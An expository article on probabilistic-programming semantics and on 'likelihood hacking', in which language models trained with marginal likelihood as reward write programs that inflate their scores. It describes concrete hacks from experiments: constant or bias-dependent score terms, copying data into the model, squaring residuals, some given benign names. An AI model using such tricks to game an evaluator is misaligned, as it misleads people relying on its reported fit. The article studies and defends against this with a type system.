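- ⟦observe(y, d)⟧ is a single point whose size is the density of d at y.
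- ⟦score(t)⟧ is a single point of size exp(t).
- ⟦let x = a in b⟧(U) = ∫ ⟦b⟧(x)(U) ⟦a⟧(dx).

The `observe` and `score` commands have only one possible result, so all that matters is its size. The last rule handles sequencing. For each value x that a can return, it takes the size that b then gives to U, and it adds these sizes up in proportion to the size that a gives to x. Applied to the coin program, the rules yield

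⟦coin⟧(y)(U) = ∫_U p^y (1 − p)^(1−y) dp.

When y = 1 and U is the set of values above one half, this is 3/8. The total over all values is 1/2, and dividing 3/8 by 1/2 gives 0.75 again.

The marginal likelihood is that total. If T is the set of all possible results, then

Z(y) = ⟦p⟧(ρ, y)(T).

When Z(y) is positive and finite, dividing the measure by it gives the posterior. For the coin, the data mass Z(0) + Z(1) is 1, as it must be for any genuine model of one flip. `score(2)` increases it from 1 to 7.39.

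A program's denotation does not include how it produces its results. To return "true" with probability 2/7, one program can draw a uniform number and test whether it is below 2/7, while another tests whether it is above 5/7. The two can return different results for the same draw, but they denote the same measure. Since log Z(y) depends only on the measure, an evaluator that computed it exactly would meet the condition that reward depends only on meaning. Meeting that condition does not stop a program from raising its reward with `score`. The coin program with `score(2)` also has a clear denotation, and its reward is 2 higher.

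*Semantics for probabilistic programming* (Staton, Yang and colleagues, 2016) had earlier used a more detailed definition, in which a program denotes a probability distribution over pairs of a weight and a result. Suppose one program flips a fair coin, multiplies its weight by 4 or 6 depending on the flip, and returns 42, while another always multiplies its weight by 5 and returns 42. The more detailed definition distinguishes these programs, but the definition by measures does not, because it uses only the average weight of each set of results. The coarser definition by measures is the appropriate one for a reward based on Z.

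### Finite, σ-finite and s-finite

The rule for sequencing contains an integral that is not guaranteed to behave well for every kernel. Probability textbooks mostly avoid this problem because their measures have total 1, but here totals can be infinite. For example, drawing x from an exponential distribution with rate 1 and weighting the draw by e^x gives every interval of positive numbers a measure equal to its length, so the whole half-line has infinite measure. Staton's *Commutative semantics for probabilistic programming* (2017) identified a class of kernels that behaves well and includes everything these programs can express.

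A measure is *finite* if its total is less than infinity. It is *σ-finite* if we can cut the space into countably many pieces of finite measure, as we can cut a line into intervals of length 1. It is *s-finite* if it is a sum of countably many finite measures, which may overlap. A kernel is finite if a single finite bound on its total holds for all inputs, and s-finite if it is a countable sum of finite kernels. The `score` kernel is not finite, because exp(t) has no upper bound as t varies. But we can divide it into the part where exp(t) is below 1, the part where it is at least 1 but below 2, and so on. Each part is bounded, and the parts sum to the original kernel, so `score` is s-finite.

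Every σ-finite measure is s-finite, since it is the sum of its finite pieces. A two-line program shows that the converse is false. The first line produces Lebesgue measure on the half-line, and the second ignores the value and returns "done". The resulting measure puts infinite mass on a single point. It is not σ-finite, because a point cannot be divided into pieces of finite mass, but it is s-finite, because it is the sum of countably many point masses of size 1. So discarding a value can produce a measure that is not σ-finite, but sequencing s-finite kernels always gives another s-finite kernel.

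Staton also proved that we can exchange the order of integration for these kernels, so two lines of a program can change places if neither uses the other's result. This property fails for some measures, such as the counting measure on the real numbers, which gives each point size 1. Suppose a program draws r uniformly between 0 and 1, "draws" s from the counting measure, and computes how much weight falls on r = s. If r comes first, exactly one value of s matches it, so the answer is 1. If s comes first, r has probability 0 of matching it, so the answer is 0. An evaluator for a language with this measure could therefore give a different reward when the two lines are swapped.

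No program in Staton's language can define the counting measure on the real numbers. Every program in the language defines a countable sum of finite measures. A finite measure can give positive size to only countably many individual points, so the same is true of a countable sum of them. The counting measure gives positive size to every real number, and there are uncountably many.

### When Z is zero or infinite

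Although s-finiteness makes Z(y) well defined, it does not make it a usable number. Staton's tutorial has an example in which an honest model has an infinite marginal likelihood. An astronomer measures the distance between two stars that are exactly 1 light-year apart. The instrument breaks down after a random time t, exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour, and the longer it runs, the more precise the measurement becomes. The final reading d follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation (2πe^(2t))^(−1/2), so its density is

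e^t · exp(−πe^(2t)(d − 1)²).

The density of t itself is e^(−t). The two factors e^t and e^(−t) cancel, leaving

Z(d) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−πe^(2t)(d − 1)²) dt.

At d = 1 the integrand is 1 for every t, so Z(1) is infinite and no posterior exists. Longer running times are less probable, but they raise the density of the exact reading by enough to cancel this. At any other reading Z is finite. It is about 1.5 at d = 1.1, 3.7 at d = 1.01 and 6.0 at d = 1.001, and it keeps rising by about 2.3 each time the reading gets ten times closer to 1.

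This program is a genuine statistical model, since we can simulate it by drawing t and then d. Staton shows that under any such model, the data for which Z is zero or infinite have probability zero, and concludes that in practice we need not worry about this example. I find this less reassuring for a reward, because the result concerns data drawn from the model itself, with unlimited precision. Real instruments round their readings, so if the astronomer records one decimal place, a reading of exactly 1.0 is quite likely. The evaluator then has to decide how to reward an infinite likelihood that involved no cheating.

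Staton and colleagues made such failures explicit in the 2016 semantics. Their normalising command returns Z and the posterior, or one of two errors, for Z = 0 and for Z = ∞. If a program returns "true" with probability 0.25 and weight 5, and "false" with probability 0.75 and weight 2, the command returns Z = 2.75 and a posterior probability of about 0.45 for "true". If a program draws x from the exponential distribution and multiplies its weight by e^x, the command returns the error for infinity. A simulation is less reliable than the semantics at detecting this error, because every run has a finite weight and so does the average of any number of runs.

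The other failure, Z = 0, happens when the data are impossible under the model, such as a count of −42 buses. No algorithm can always detect it. Staton's proof uses a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, calls the number of tosses k, and observes that a given Turing machine halts after exactly k steps. Z is positive if the machine halts, because one value of k fits, and zero if it runs forever. Detecting Z = 0 for every such program would solve the halting problem, so even an evaluator with unlimited time could not compute this reward correctly for all programs.

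Borgström and colleagues excluded infinite totals by restricting `score`, which multiplies a run's weight by its argument. The argument must be above 0 and at most 1, so no program's total can exceed 1. A looser bound would not be enough, because their language allows recursion. They consider a program that flips a fair coin, doubles its weight and starts again on heads, and stops on tails. A run with k heads has probability 1/2^(k+1) and weight 2^k, so it contributes 1/2 to the total. Summing over all k gives an infinite total, even though the program stops with probability 1 and never multiplies its weight by more than 2 at a time. If the program returns a Gaussian value, every interval of results has infinite measure, so the measure is not even σ-finite. It is still s-finite, because it is a sum of countably many Gaussian measures, each scaled by 1/2.

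Their limit on scores works for posteriors but is awkward for likelihoods. The density of 1.42 in the bus example is too large to be a score. A modeller could divide all densities by a common constant without changing the posterior, but this would change Z. No constant is large enough for the astronomer's densities, which have no upper bound. Borgström and colleagues mention the alternative of allowing any score but accepting only programs with a finite total.

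### Units and base measures

A density is always relative to some other measure, called the *base measure*. If a distribution ν has density f with respect to the base measure μ, then

ν(U) = ∫_U f dμ.

For data such as coin flips, the usual base measure counts outcomes, so densities are probabilities and never exceed 1. For a length or a time, the usual base measure is length on the real line, whose value depends on the unit of measurement.

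A Gaussian model of a length with mean 1 metre and standard deviation 0.1 metres has a density at its mean of 3.99 per metre, or 0.00399 per millimetre. The logarithms of these two numbers are 1.38 and −5.52, which differ by ln 1000 ≈ 6.91. With 100 measurements the difference is 691. So changing the unit shifts the log-likelihood of every model by the same constant, regardless of how well the model fits. Staton, in *Semantic models of higher order probability theory*, calculates a marginal likelihood of 2.16 for a small model of a decay time, without giving a unit. If the time were in hours, the same calculation in minutes would give 0.036. A marginal likelihood above 1 therefore reveals a fault when the data are discrete, but not when they are continuous.

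The constant does no harm if all submissions share it, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. It becomes a problem when a submission can change the base measure, or when branches of the same program use different ones. Staton illustrates the second case with grade averages, which run up to 4 in the United States and up to 10 in India. Suppose 1% of students in each country have exactly the maximum and the rest are spread evenly below it. A student who is equally likely to come from either country has an average of exactly 4. The student is certainly American, because 1% of American students have exactly 4 and the probability that an Indian student does is zero.

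The program gets this wrong if each branch uses the customary density for its distribution. The 1% of Americans at the maximum have density 1 at 4, relative to a measure concentrated on that point. The other Americans have density 0.25 and the other Indians 0.1, relative to length. The American total is then 0.5 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.25) ≈ 0.129 and the Indian total is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.050, so the program gives a probability of only 72% that the student is American. The correct calculation uses the same base measure throughout, which is length plus a point of size 1 at 4 and another at 10. Under this measure, the evenly spread grades have density 0 at those two points, so only the Americans at the maximum contribute and Z = 0.005. Using the customary densities gives Z = 0.178, about 36 times too large. Staton and colleagues avoided such mixtures in 2016 by attaching one chosen base measure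 to each type of data and allowing only continuous densities.

### Observations inside random branches

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) shows that, even with a single unit, simply multiplying densities leads to paradoxes when a program decides at random whether to observe something.

The difficulty appears if we change the length example so that the program first flips a fair coin. On heads it observes the measured length of 1 metre from the Gaussian model, and on tails it observes nothing and keeps weight 1. In metres, the posterior probability of heads is 3.99/(3.99 + 1), or 80%. In millimetres it is 0.00399/(0.00399 + 1), or 0.4%. The same program and measurement give opposite conclusions depending on the unit, because only the heads runs contain the constant and it no longer cancels.

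Jacobs fixes this by returning to the limit that justifies densities. An exact measurement has probability zero, so we replace it with an interval of small width ε and let ε shrink to 0. The weight on heads is then a probability, about 3.99ε with ε in metres, and converting to millimetres leaves it unchanged. The weight on tails is still 1. As ε shrinks, the probability of heads goes to 0 in any unit, which is reasonable because heads requires an exact match, which has probability zero, and tails requires no match. To avoid computing a limit every time, the language accumulates infinitesimal probabilities such as 3.99ε instead of densities. A run with two such observations has a weight proportional to ε², and when weights are added, the terms with the fewest factors of ε dominate. This also solves the grades problem, because only Americans with the top grade have a weight without a factor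 of ε.

The programmer also has to specify which limit they mean, because different intervals can give different answers. Draw x and y independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and suppose we learn that they are equal. If "equal" is the limit of |x − y| < ε, then y remains uniform, with a mean of 1/2. If it is the limit of |x/y − 1| < ε, the permitted gap grows with y, so larger values become more likely and the mean is 2/3. Probability theorists call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (2026) therefore holds that anyone who conditions on a bare event of probability zero must also specify the shrinking neighbourhoods around it. Jacobs's language lets the programmer specify them.

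The repair gives sensible posteriors, but it would not make Z a safe reward. With ordinary densities, a program that always observes the length has a higher Z than one that observes it only on heads when the unit is metres (3.99 against 2.49), but a lower Z when the unit is millimetres (0.004 against 0.502). With infinitesimal probabilities, the program that always observes the length always has the lower Z, because its Z shrinks with ε while the other's stays near one half. A model trained on either reward could gain by learning to avoid observing the data. To prevent this, an evaluator has to make sure that every run of every submission observes each measurement exactly once, relative to the same base measure.

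## How a program can report a high likelihood without fitting the data

Statisticians usually build a model in a cycle: they propose one, fit it to data, criticise the fit and revise. Several research groups now hand much of this work to language models. The usual reason, given in *RefineStat* (2025), is that these models can draw on knowledge from many fields and suggest approaches that used to come only from human experts. *AutoStan* (2026) describes several such systems. In one from 2024, a single language model writes the probabilistic programs and criticises them. In another, by Domke, a language model writes many candidate programs from an informal description, and the system averages their predictions.

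Such systems need a score to distinguish good programs from bad ones, and the marginal likelihood is the obvious candidate. *Sequential Monte Carlo Program Synthesis with Refinement Proposals* (2026) uses it even when the goal is a program without randomness, because a probabilistic program that captures the structure of the solution gives the examples a higher likelihood. Domke's Bayesian average also depends on it, because it weights each program by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. If a program's reported log-likelihood were 10 too high, the program would get about 22,000 times too much weight, even without any training.

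A program's reported likelihood also matters to a proposal in AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories of the observed data. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train the system to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which may involve sampling candidate theories and weighting them. If the theories are probabilistic programs, and each program's reported likelihood helps to set its weight, then a theory could gain weight by reporting a high likelihood even if it explains none of the data.

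### The game and the definition

Karwowski and colleagues treat the problem as a game between whoever writes the program and a trusted scorer. The designer first fixes the *data interface*, a list of the data variables and their types, such as three coin flips that are each 0 or 1. The language model writes a program p that takes the data as input. The scorer then draws data y from a distribution H, which the program cannot influence, and pays

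reward = log Z(ρ, y),

where ρ stands for the known parameters. The scorer follows the rules of the language exactly and makes no numerical mistakes, so any undeserved reward has to come from what the language allows.

For each ρ, the data mass is

M(ρ) = ∫ Z(ρ, y) dy,

with a sum in place of the integral when the data are discrete. A program commits *likelihood hacking* if M(ρ) differs from 1 for at least one ρ. The definition ignores both the actual data and the intentions of the program's author.

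A genuine model has a total probability of 1 across all possible data sets, so it can make one data set more probable only by making others less probable. This is why a high marginal likelihood is evidence of a good fit. A program that can increase its total, M, can report a higher likelihood for one data set without lowering it for others, so M is the right quantity to check.

We can make this exact. If M is positive and finite, then q(y) = Z(y)/M is a genuine probability distribution, and log Z(y) = log M + log q(y). If H has density h, the average reward is therefore

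log M + ∫ h(y) log h(y) dy − KL(h‖q).

The middle term depends only on the data. The last is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the true distribution and is zero only when they agree. When M = 1, the first term vanishes, and Karwowski and colleagues show that maximising the reward is then the same as finding the closest fit. Otherwise, a program can also raise its reward through the first term, without fitting the data any better.

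Suppose H produces three flips of a fair coin. The best genuine model gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its log-likelihood is always log(1/8) ≈ −2.08. A model that wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.9 averages −3.61. Adding `score(2)` to the wrong model raises its average by 2 to −1.61, which is higher than the correct model's.

### Three flips, eight data sets

Three flips have only eight possible outcomes, so we can compute M by adding up eight values of Z. The table gives Z for two of the outcomes.

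| Program | Z, three heads | Z, two heads then a tail | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Unknown bias, uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 1 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown bias, with `score(2)` | 1.85 | 0.62 | 7.39 |
| Unknown bias, each flip observed twice | 0.143 | 0.0095 | 0.34 |
| Fair coin, density of each flip added to itself | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Probability of heads set to the observed flip | 1 | 1 | 8 |
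| No observation at all | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The first three programs in the table are genuine models, including the third, which scores very well on three heads but which a single tail rules out. If the scorer reused the same three heads throughout training, the third program would get the highest score a genuine model can get, log 1 = 0. This would be overfitting, which fresh data would reveal. Fresh data don't reveal the fault in the other programs, because it is the same for all data.

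A constant score is the simplest hack, since it multiplies M by the same factor as Z.

Observing data twice has a less obvious effect. For a single flip under a uniform bias p, the weight after a head becomes p² instead of p, and

Z(1) = ∫₀¹ p² dp = 1/3.

By symmetry Z(0) is also 1/3, so M = 2/3. The program meets the definition of likelihood hacking, but it has lowered its reward. A program that only repeats an observation of discrete data never raises its reward, because each weight is a probability and squaring a probability never increases it.

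The sixth program uses a command that adds two densities without dividing by two. The result adds up to 2 over the possible outcomes of each flip, and to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 over those of three flips. A proper mixture would multiply each density by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

The seventh program reads the observed flips, sets each flip's probability of heads to the value it read, and then observes the flip. Every recorded flip, heads or tails, therefore has probability 1, so Z is 1 for all eight data sets and M is 8. An alarm for rewards above 0 would never catch this program, because its reward is always exactly 0. A genuine model, however, could earn 0 on at most one of the eight data sets.

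A program that never observes anything gets the same result more simply, because its weight stays at 1. A program that observes an invented constant instead of the data also leaves the data unexplained, and doing so can raise its weight.

### Continuous data

For measurements such as lengths, densities can exceed 1, and then repeating an observation can pay. Let N(y; μ, σ) be the Gaussian density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Squaring it gives

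N(y; μ, σ)² = (1/(2σ√π)) · N(y; μ, σ/√2).

The second factor integrates to 1, so M = 1/(2σ√π). M exceeds 1 only if σ is below 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. With σ = 1, M is 0.28, and with σ = 0.1 it is 2.82. For 100 measurements with σ = 0.1, the data mass is 2.82¹⁰⁰, which adds about 104 to log M.

The threshold of 0.28 has no physical meaning because it depends on the unit of measurement. A standard deviation of 0.1 metres is also 100 millimetres, and in millimetres M is 0.0028. Observing the same datum twice therefore raises log M in metres and lowers it in millimetres. At the threshold, M is exactly 1, and the program correctly does not count as hacking even though it observes the datum twice, because it reports the likelihood of a genuine model, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

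Copying the data into the model can raise the reward far more with continuous data than with coin flips. A program that observes y from a Gaussian centred on y, with a standard deviation of 0.001, reports a density of 399 and a reward of 5.99, whatever y is. Shrinking the standard deviation raises the reward without limit. Z is the same for every point on an infinite line, so M is infinite.

A score can also depend on values the program draws. In the one-flip model with a uniform bias, adding `score(−log p)` divides each run's weight by p. After a head, the weight is p/p = 1, so Z(1) = 1. After a tail, it is (1 − p)/p, which grows so fast as p approaches 0 that Z(0) is infinite. Someone who reads only that line of code might think it mildly favors small p.

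The scorer in the game computes the likelihood of all these programs correctly, so the error is in the evaluator's rules.

### The command that makes it easy

Nearly every widely used probabilistic language has something like `score`. The Python library PyMC calls it `Potential`, which its documentation describes as adding an arbitrary term to the model's log-probability. Stan, a language for statistical models, has the statement `target +=`. According to Stan's *Increment log density*, its argument can be any expression, and a modeller can write an entire model this way. NumPyro's *Pyro Primitives* and Birch's *Probability* both describe a `factor` command that does the same. Karwowski and colleagues also list Pyro, WebPPL and Turing.jl as having such a command. The older language BUGS lacks one, so modellers observe an invented count of 0 from a Poisson distribution with rate λ, which multiplies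 the weight by e^(−λ).

Modellers have good reasons to want this freedom. A reply in the Pyro forum thread *How is model conditioned using pyro.sample in factor?* notes that `factor` is handy when someone already has code for a likelihood, possibly unnormalised, and does not want to wrap it in a distribution object.

The examples in PyMC's documentation show how easily ordinary practice meets the definition of likelihood hacking. One keeps only positive values of a standard Gaussian variable by adding minus infinity to the log-probability of the others. Half the prior probability disappears, so M = 0.5. Another draws an upper limit m uniformly between 1 and 100 and adds log(1/m) to favour small limits, which gives

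M = (1/99) ∫₁¹⁰⁰ (1/m) dm = ln(100)/99 ≈ 0.047.

A third example writes out a Gaussian likelihood by hand for three data points and leaves out the constant 1/√(2π). The documentation correctly notes that an observed Gaussian variable would give the same result, meaning the same posterior, but the marginal likelihood differs. Each omitted constant multiplies it by 2.51, so M for the three points is about 15.7, and log Z rises by 2.76. Nobody intended to cheat, but if submissions were scored by log Z, this one would beat an identical model written the usual way.

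Stan requires a model's density only up to a constant that does not depend on the parameters. Its built-in densities also come in an unnormalised form, which drops a constant that Stan leaves undefined. An evaluator that uses Stan to compute rewards therefore has to disable this form, as Karwowski and colleagues did.

Simulating data from the program and comparing them with the real data may not expose an inflated score. According to PyMC's documentation, forward simulation ignores `Potential` terms. If the program inflates its score with such a term, the simulated data would come from the program without that bonus and might look reasonable.

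### Training on three coin flips in PyMC

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether a language model would find such tricks when its reward was log Z. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write PyMC programs for three binary observations. Each training step requested 160 programs for each of five prompts.

The evaluator estimated log Z by *sequential Monte Carlo*. It started with 500 random draws from the prior, introduced the data gradually, and repeatedly discarded low-weight draws and duplicated high-weight ones. The average weights along the way gave an estimate of Z. The researchers capped rewards at 20 to keep training stable and excluded programs that failed to run from the update.

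With discrete data like these, a clearly positive reward is proof of a hack. To catch hacks that earn less, the researchers took five to ten programs every five steps, estimated Z for each of the eight possible data sets, and summed the estimates to get M. They flagged a program if log M was more than 0.05 away from 0, a margin that allows for estimation error. This check takes little computation for three flips, but 30 flips would require about a billion estimates per program.

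| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using `Potential` | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with reward above 0 | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the cap of 20 | 5 | 12 |

Every program with a reward above 3 contained an added score. The simplest added a constant of 9.21, which multiplies Z by 10,000 for every data set, and earned a reward of 8.39. Another added 10 when the coin's bias was close to one half and subtracted 1,000 otherwise. It earned 5.36 rather than 10 because three fair flips have a log-probability of −2.08 and few prior draws fell in that narrow band.

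Several programs added a term that grows as the bias p approaches 0 or 1, so a few chance draws near those values can contribute an enormous weight. One such term, −10 log(p + 10⁻⁶), is worth 6.9 at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.001, and the program that used it reached the cap. Three programs across both runs used the same variant, which adds −log p − log(1 − p), apart from tiny constants.

Some of these terms had names that suggested a legitimate purpose. One called "regularisation" added −10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶), which equals about 138 when p is exactly one half. Others had names such as "bias_prior" and "smoothness". People who write such terms by hand give them similar names, and a model trained on their code would do so too, so the names alone don't show that the model was disguising the terms.

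One generated program copied the data indirectly, a variant of the seventh row of the earlier table. It converted each observed flip to log-odds, divided the result by a random positive number, and converted back to a probability. Probabilities of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, which stay infinite after the division, so the probability of heads came out equal to the flip. The check over all eight data sets flagged the program.

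Another program observed each flip twice, once as a coin flip and once as a draw from a beta distribution, and also added a score. The second observation added nothing to the reward because that beta distribution has density 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so all of the extra reward came from the score.

### Whether training made hacking more common

The 106 programs with positive rewards show that a small language model writes some hacks and that the reward function rewards them. It is less clear that training increased the number of hacks. The numbers in the paper support a weaker claim than the abstract in the conference proceedings, which says that training drove violation rates "well above the untrained-model baseline".

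A heuristic classifier flagged 0.79% of the 1,400 baseline programs, which came from seven untrained models, none of them the model used in the training runs. The closest comparison from training is the exhaustive check, which flagged 11 of 961 sampled programs (1.1%) in six runs without a safety checker. The two methods differ, and so few programs were flagged that chance alone could easily explain the gap. The highest rates in any single check were 12.5% and 20%, but each check covered at most ten programs, so these rates reflect one or two flagged programs.

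`Potential` appeared in 4.6% of valid programs in the first run and 3.6% in the second. The system prompt listed `Potential` among the allowed constructs, along with a command for user-defined densities, so some use was to be expected. Each percentage covers a whole run, so it doesn't show whether use rose during training.

One hack with a reward of 7.62 dates from step 0, when the model had presumably not yet been updated, and another reached the cap at step 1. With 800 programs requested at every step, behaviour that occurs once in several hundred programs will appear within the first step or two. The trainers may therefore have discovered these hacks mostly by sampling enough programs to see what the model could already do.

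Even so, the reward strongly favored these programs. If 159 programs in a group of 160 earn the same reward and one earns more, GRPO gives that one an advantage of √159 ≈ 12.6 and each of the others −0.08. These values don't depend on how much more it earns, so capping rewards at 20 hardly weakens the signal. However, on average only about two programs per step had a positive reward, and the runs ended after fewer than 30 steps, so they don't show what would have happened after several hundred.

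The researchers also rechecked 108 programs that had received positive rewards, including two from steps that were cut short. They found numerical evidence of hacking in 86 and could not settle the other 22. An estimate based on 500 draws can be slightly above 0 for an honest program whose Z is close to 1, so a small positive reward is weaker proof of hacking in practice than in theory.

### Regression: rewarding bad predictions

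A second task was to write a *linear regression*, which predicts a number y from another number x using a slope β. In a PyMC version with three inputs, the trained model wrote an ordinary regression at step 11 and added the term log σ − 1, where σ is the size of the prediction errors. A code comment described the term as an optional prior to make the model easier to identify. The term multiplies each run's weight by σ/e, so M is the prior average of σ divided by e. The program drew σ from a half-Cauchy distribution, a popular choice whose average is infinite, so M is infinite too. However, the term lowers the weight of every run in which σ is below 2.72, and may well have reduced the program's reward.

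For a longer run, Karwowski and colleagues switched to Stan and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. They trained it for 200 steps, with 256 programs per step, on eight training points and eight test points. The reward was the average over test points of

log Z(training data and the test point) − log Z(training data),

which measures how well a program predicts a new point from the old ones. This closes one loophole, because a constant added once per program appears in both terms and cancels. A constant added for each data point does not cancel, since the first term contains one more point than the second.

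The most striking program appeared at step 88. For each point, it computed the residual, the difference between y and the prediction βx, and added the square of the residual to the score. A Gaussian model subtracts half the square, so larger errors lower the likelihood. In this program, larger errors raised the score. It received a reward of 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. The reward would have been infinite if the evaluator had not used a limited range of slopes. The researchers capped rewards at 50 for training.

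One of the prompts had again contained a similar example, a "compact high-score pattern" that adds two Gaussian log-densities for the same y, with standard deviations 1 and 0.5. By the paper's definition this example is a hack, but not a high-scoring one (M ≈ 0.36 per point). The researchers had made sure that none of their examples was. At step 120 the model produced a version that multiplies the second log-density by β. For any β below −0.25 the sum increases with the size of the residual, so this small edit had turned the pattern into a high-scoring hack.

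Despite rewards like these, hacking did not become dominant. The share of groups containing a hack rose slightly during training, with an estimated slope of 0.068, but the 95% interval (−0.002 to 0.138) includes zero, as does the interval for the share of reward that came from hacks. The average reward levelled off.

Karwowski and colleagues attribute this mainly to a loss of variety. By the end, only about 5% of the programs were distinct, and most were correct models with unremarkable scores, so GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from. The researchers did not have time to try the usual remedies, such as a bonus for variety or a store of earlier high-scoring programs. With such a store, the model could have kept learning from the program with the reward of 1,841.57.

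## A typed language in which every program is a genuine model

None of those hacks relied on a mistake by the scorer. They worked because the language allowed programs whose data mass is not 1. Karwowski and colleagues therefore designed a smaller language in which nobody can write such a program. It keeps `sample`, `observe`, `return`, sequencing and conditionals, and adds three restrictions:

- A program must observe each datum exactly once and may not use it in any other way beforehand. It cannot observe anything except data.
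- There is no `score` command.
- A program cannot add two densities, though it can mix them with weights that add up to 1.

A type checker enforces these restrictions before the program runs, so the scorer itself does not have to change.

### Keeping data apart from other variables

Types usually record what sort of value an expression has, such as a real number or a coin flip. Here they also record which data each part of a program observes. The checker keeps two lists, or *contexts*. Γ lists ordinary variables, such as known parameters and values the program has drawn, and a program can use these as often as it likes. Δ lists data that the program has yet to observe. The checker works with three kinds of statement:

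- Γ ⊢ t : T means that t is an expression of type T.
- Γ ⊢ D : Prob(T) means that D is a probability distribution over values of type T.
- Γ; Δ ⊢ p : P(T) means that p is a program that observes exactly the data in Δ and returns a random result of type T.

Only the statement about programs mentions Δ, so expressions and distributions cannot refer to unobserved data. A program therefore cannot centre a Gaussian on the value it is about to observe.

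Each typing rule has its conditions above a line and its conclusion below. The rule for observing is

```
         Γ ⊢ D : Prob(T)
─────────────────────────────────
 Γ; x : T ⊢ observe(x, D) : P(T)
```

If D is a distribution built only from ordinary variables, then `observe(x, D)` is a program that uses x as its only datum and returns the value of x.

The rule for running one program after another is

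```
 Γ; Δ₁ ⊢ p₁ : P(U)     Γ, v : U; Δ₂ ⊢ p₂ : P(T)
────────────────────────────────────────────────
     Γ; Δ₁ ⊔ Δ₂ ⊢ let v ← p₁ in p₂ : P(T)
```

The symbol ⊔ joins two lists that have no datum in common, so each datum goes to either p₁ or p₂. The result of p₁ is available in p₂ as an ordinary variable named v.

This is how a datum becomes an ordinary variable. In the following program, adapted from one in the paper, x and y are both data:

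```
let β ← sample(gauss(0, 1)) in
let a ← observe(x, gauss(0, 1)) in
observe(y, gauss(β·a, 1))
```

After the second line, the program can refer to the value of x as a, which it uses here to predict y. The weight already includes the density of x, and the program cannot observe the same value again because `observe` accepts only names from Δ, and a is in Γ.

For conditionals the rule is

```
 Γ; Δ_b ⊢ p : P(2)    Γ; Δ ⊢ p₁ : P(T)    Γ; Δ ⊢ p₂ : P(T)
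───────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
        Γ; Δ_b ⊔ Δ ⊢ if p then p₁ else p₂ : P(T)
```

Here 2 is the type with two values. The program p chooses the branch and may observe its own data, Δ_b. Both branches must observe the same remaining data, Δ. For example, a program can toss a fair coin and observe y from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 on heads or 10 on tails, which gives a proper mixture of the two Gaussians. But the checker rejects the program behind Jacobs's paradox, which observes a length on heads and nothing on tails.

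The rules for `return` and `sample` both require an empty Δ, so no datum can be left unused. Karwowski and colleagues call this treatment of data "affine", which usually means "at most once", but their rules require each datum to be used exactly once. The difference matters because a program that could ignore a coin flip would have a data mass of 2.

### Why the data mass is always 1

The soundness theorem states that M(ρ) = 1 for every well-typed program and all values ρ of its ordinary variables. The proof is by induction on how the program is built. It checks the three simplest programs and then shows that sequencing and conditionals preserve the property.

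The program `return(t)` uses no data, so the only possible data set is the empty one, and M = Z. Its single result has weight 1, so M = 1.

For `sample(D)`, M is the total of D, so every distribution in the language must have total 1. Gaussian and coin-flip distributions do if their parameters are valid. The language ensures this by replacing any non-positive standard deviation with 1 and any probability outside [0, 1] with the nearer endpoint. Mixtures have total 1 because their weights add up to 1.

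For `observe(x, D)`, Z(x) is the density of D at x. Integrating it over all x gives the total probability of D, which is 1. This requires D to stay the same as x varies, which it does because x cannot appear in D.

**Sequencing.** Suppose p₁ observes y₁ and p₂ observes y₂. Let μ be the measure that p₁ gives to its results when the datum is y₁, and let Z₂(u, y₂) be the total weight of p₂ when p₁ has returned u. The combined program has

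Z(y₁, y₂) = ∫ Z₂(u, y₂) μ(du).

To find M we integrate this over y₂ and y₁. Swapping the integrals over u and y₂ gives

M = ∫ ( ∫ [ ∫ Z₂(u, y₂) dy₂ ] μ(du) ) dy₁.

By the induction hypothesis for p₂, the expression in square brackets is 1 for every u. What remains inside the round brackets is the total of μ, which is Z₁(y₁), so

M = ∫ Z₁(y₁) dy₁ = 1

by the hypothesis for p₁. The swap is valid because the weights are never negative and the measures are s-finite.

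The hypothesis for p₂ holds for every u, including one that p₁ copied from y₁, so a program may reuse a datum after observing it. In the example above, we first integrate the density of y, which gives 1 for any β and a, and then integrate over x.

**Conditionals.** Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that the choosing program p gives to the two branches. They may depend on its own data y_b, but not on the data y that the branches observe. Then

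Z(y_b, y) = w₁(y_b) Z₁(y) + w₂(y_b) Z₂(y).

Integrating over y turns both Z₁ and Z₂ into 1 and leaves w₁ + w₂, the total weight of p. Integrating this weight over y_b gives 1 by the hypothesis for p.

### Relaxing one restriction at a time

The programs in this table all model a single coin flip, and each breaks one of the rules.

| Rule broken | Program | M | Where the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
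| No `score` | Fair coin, plus `score(2)` | 7.39 | `score(2)` uses no data, and its total is e², not 1 |
| No added densities | Fair coin, plus ten unused draws from a Gaussian density added to itself | 1,024 | Sample: D has total 2 |
| Observe only data | Fair coin, plus observing the constant 0 from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.001 | 399 | Observe: there is no datum to integrate over |
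| Observe a datum once | Unknown bias, uniform between 0 and 1, observing the flip twice | 0.67 | Sequencing: p₁ and p₂ share the flip, so we cannot integrate over it separately |
| No use of unobserved data in a distribution | Probability of heads set to the flip | 2 | Observe: D changes with the flip |
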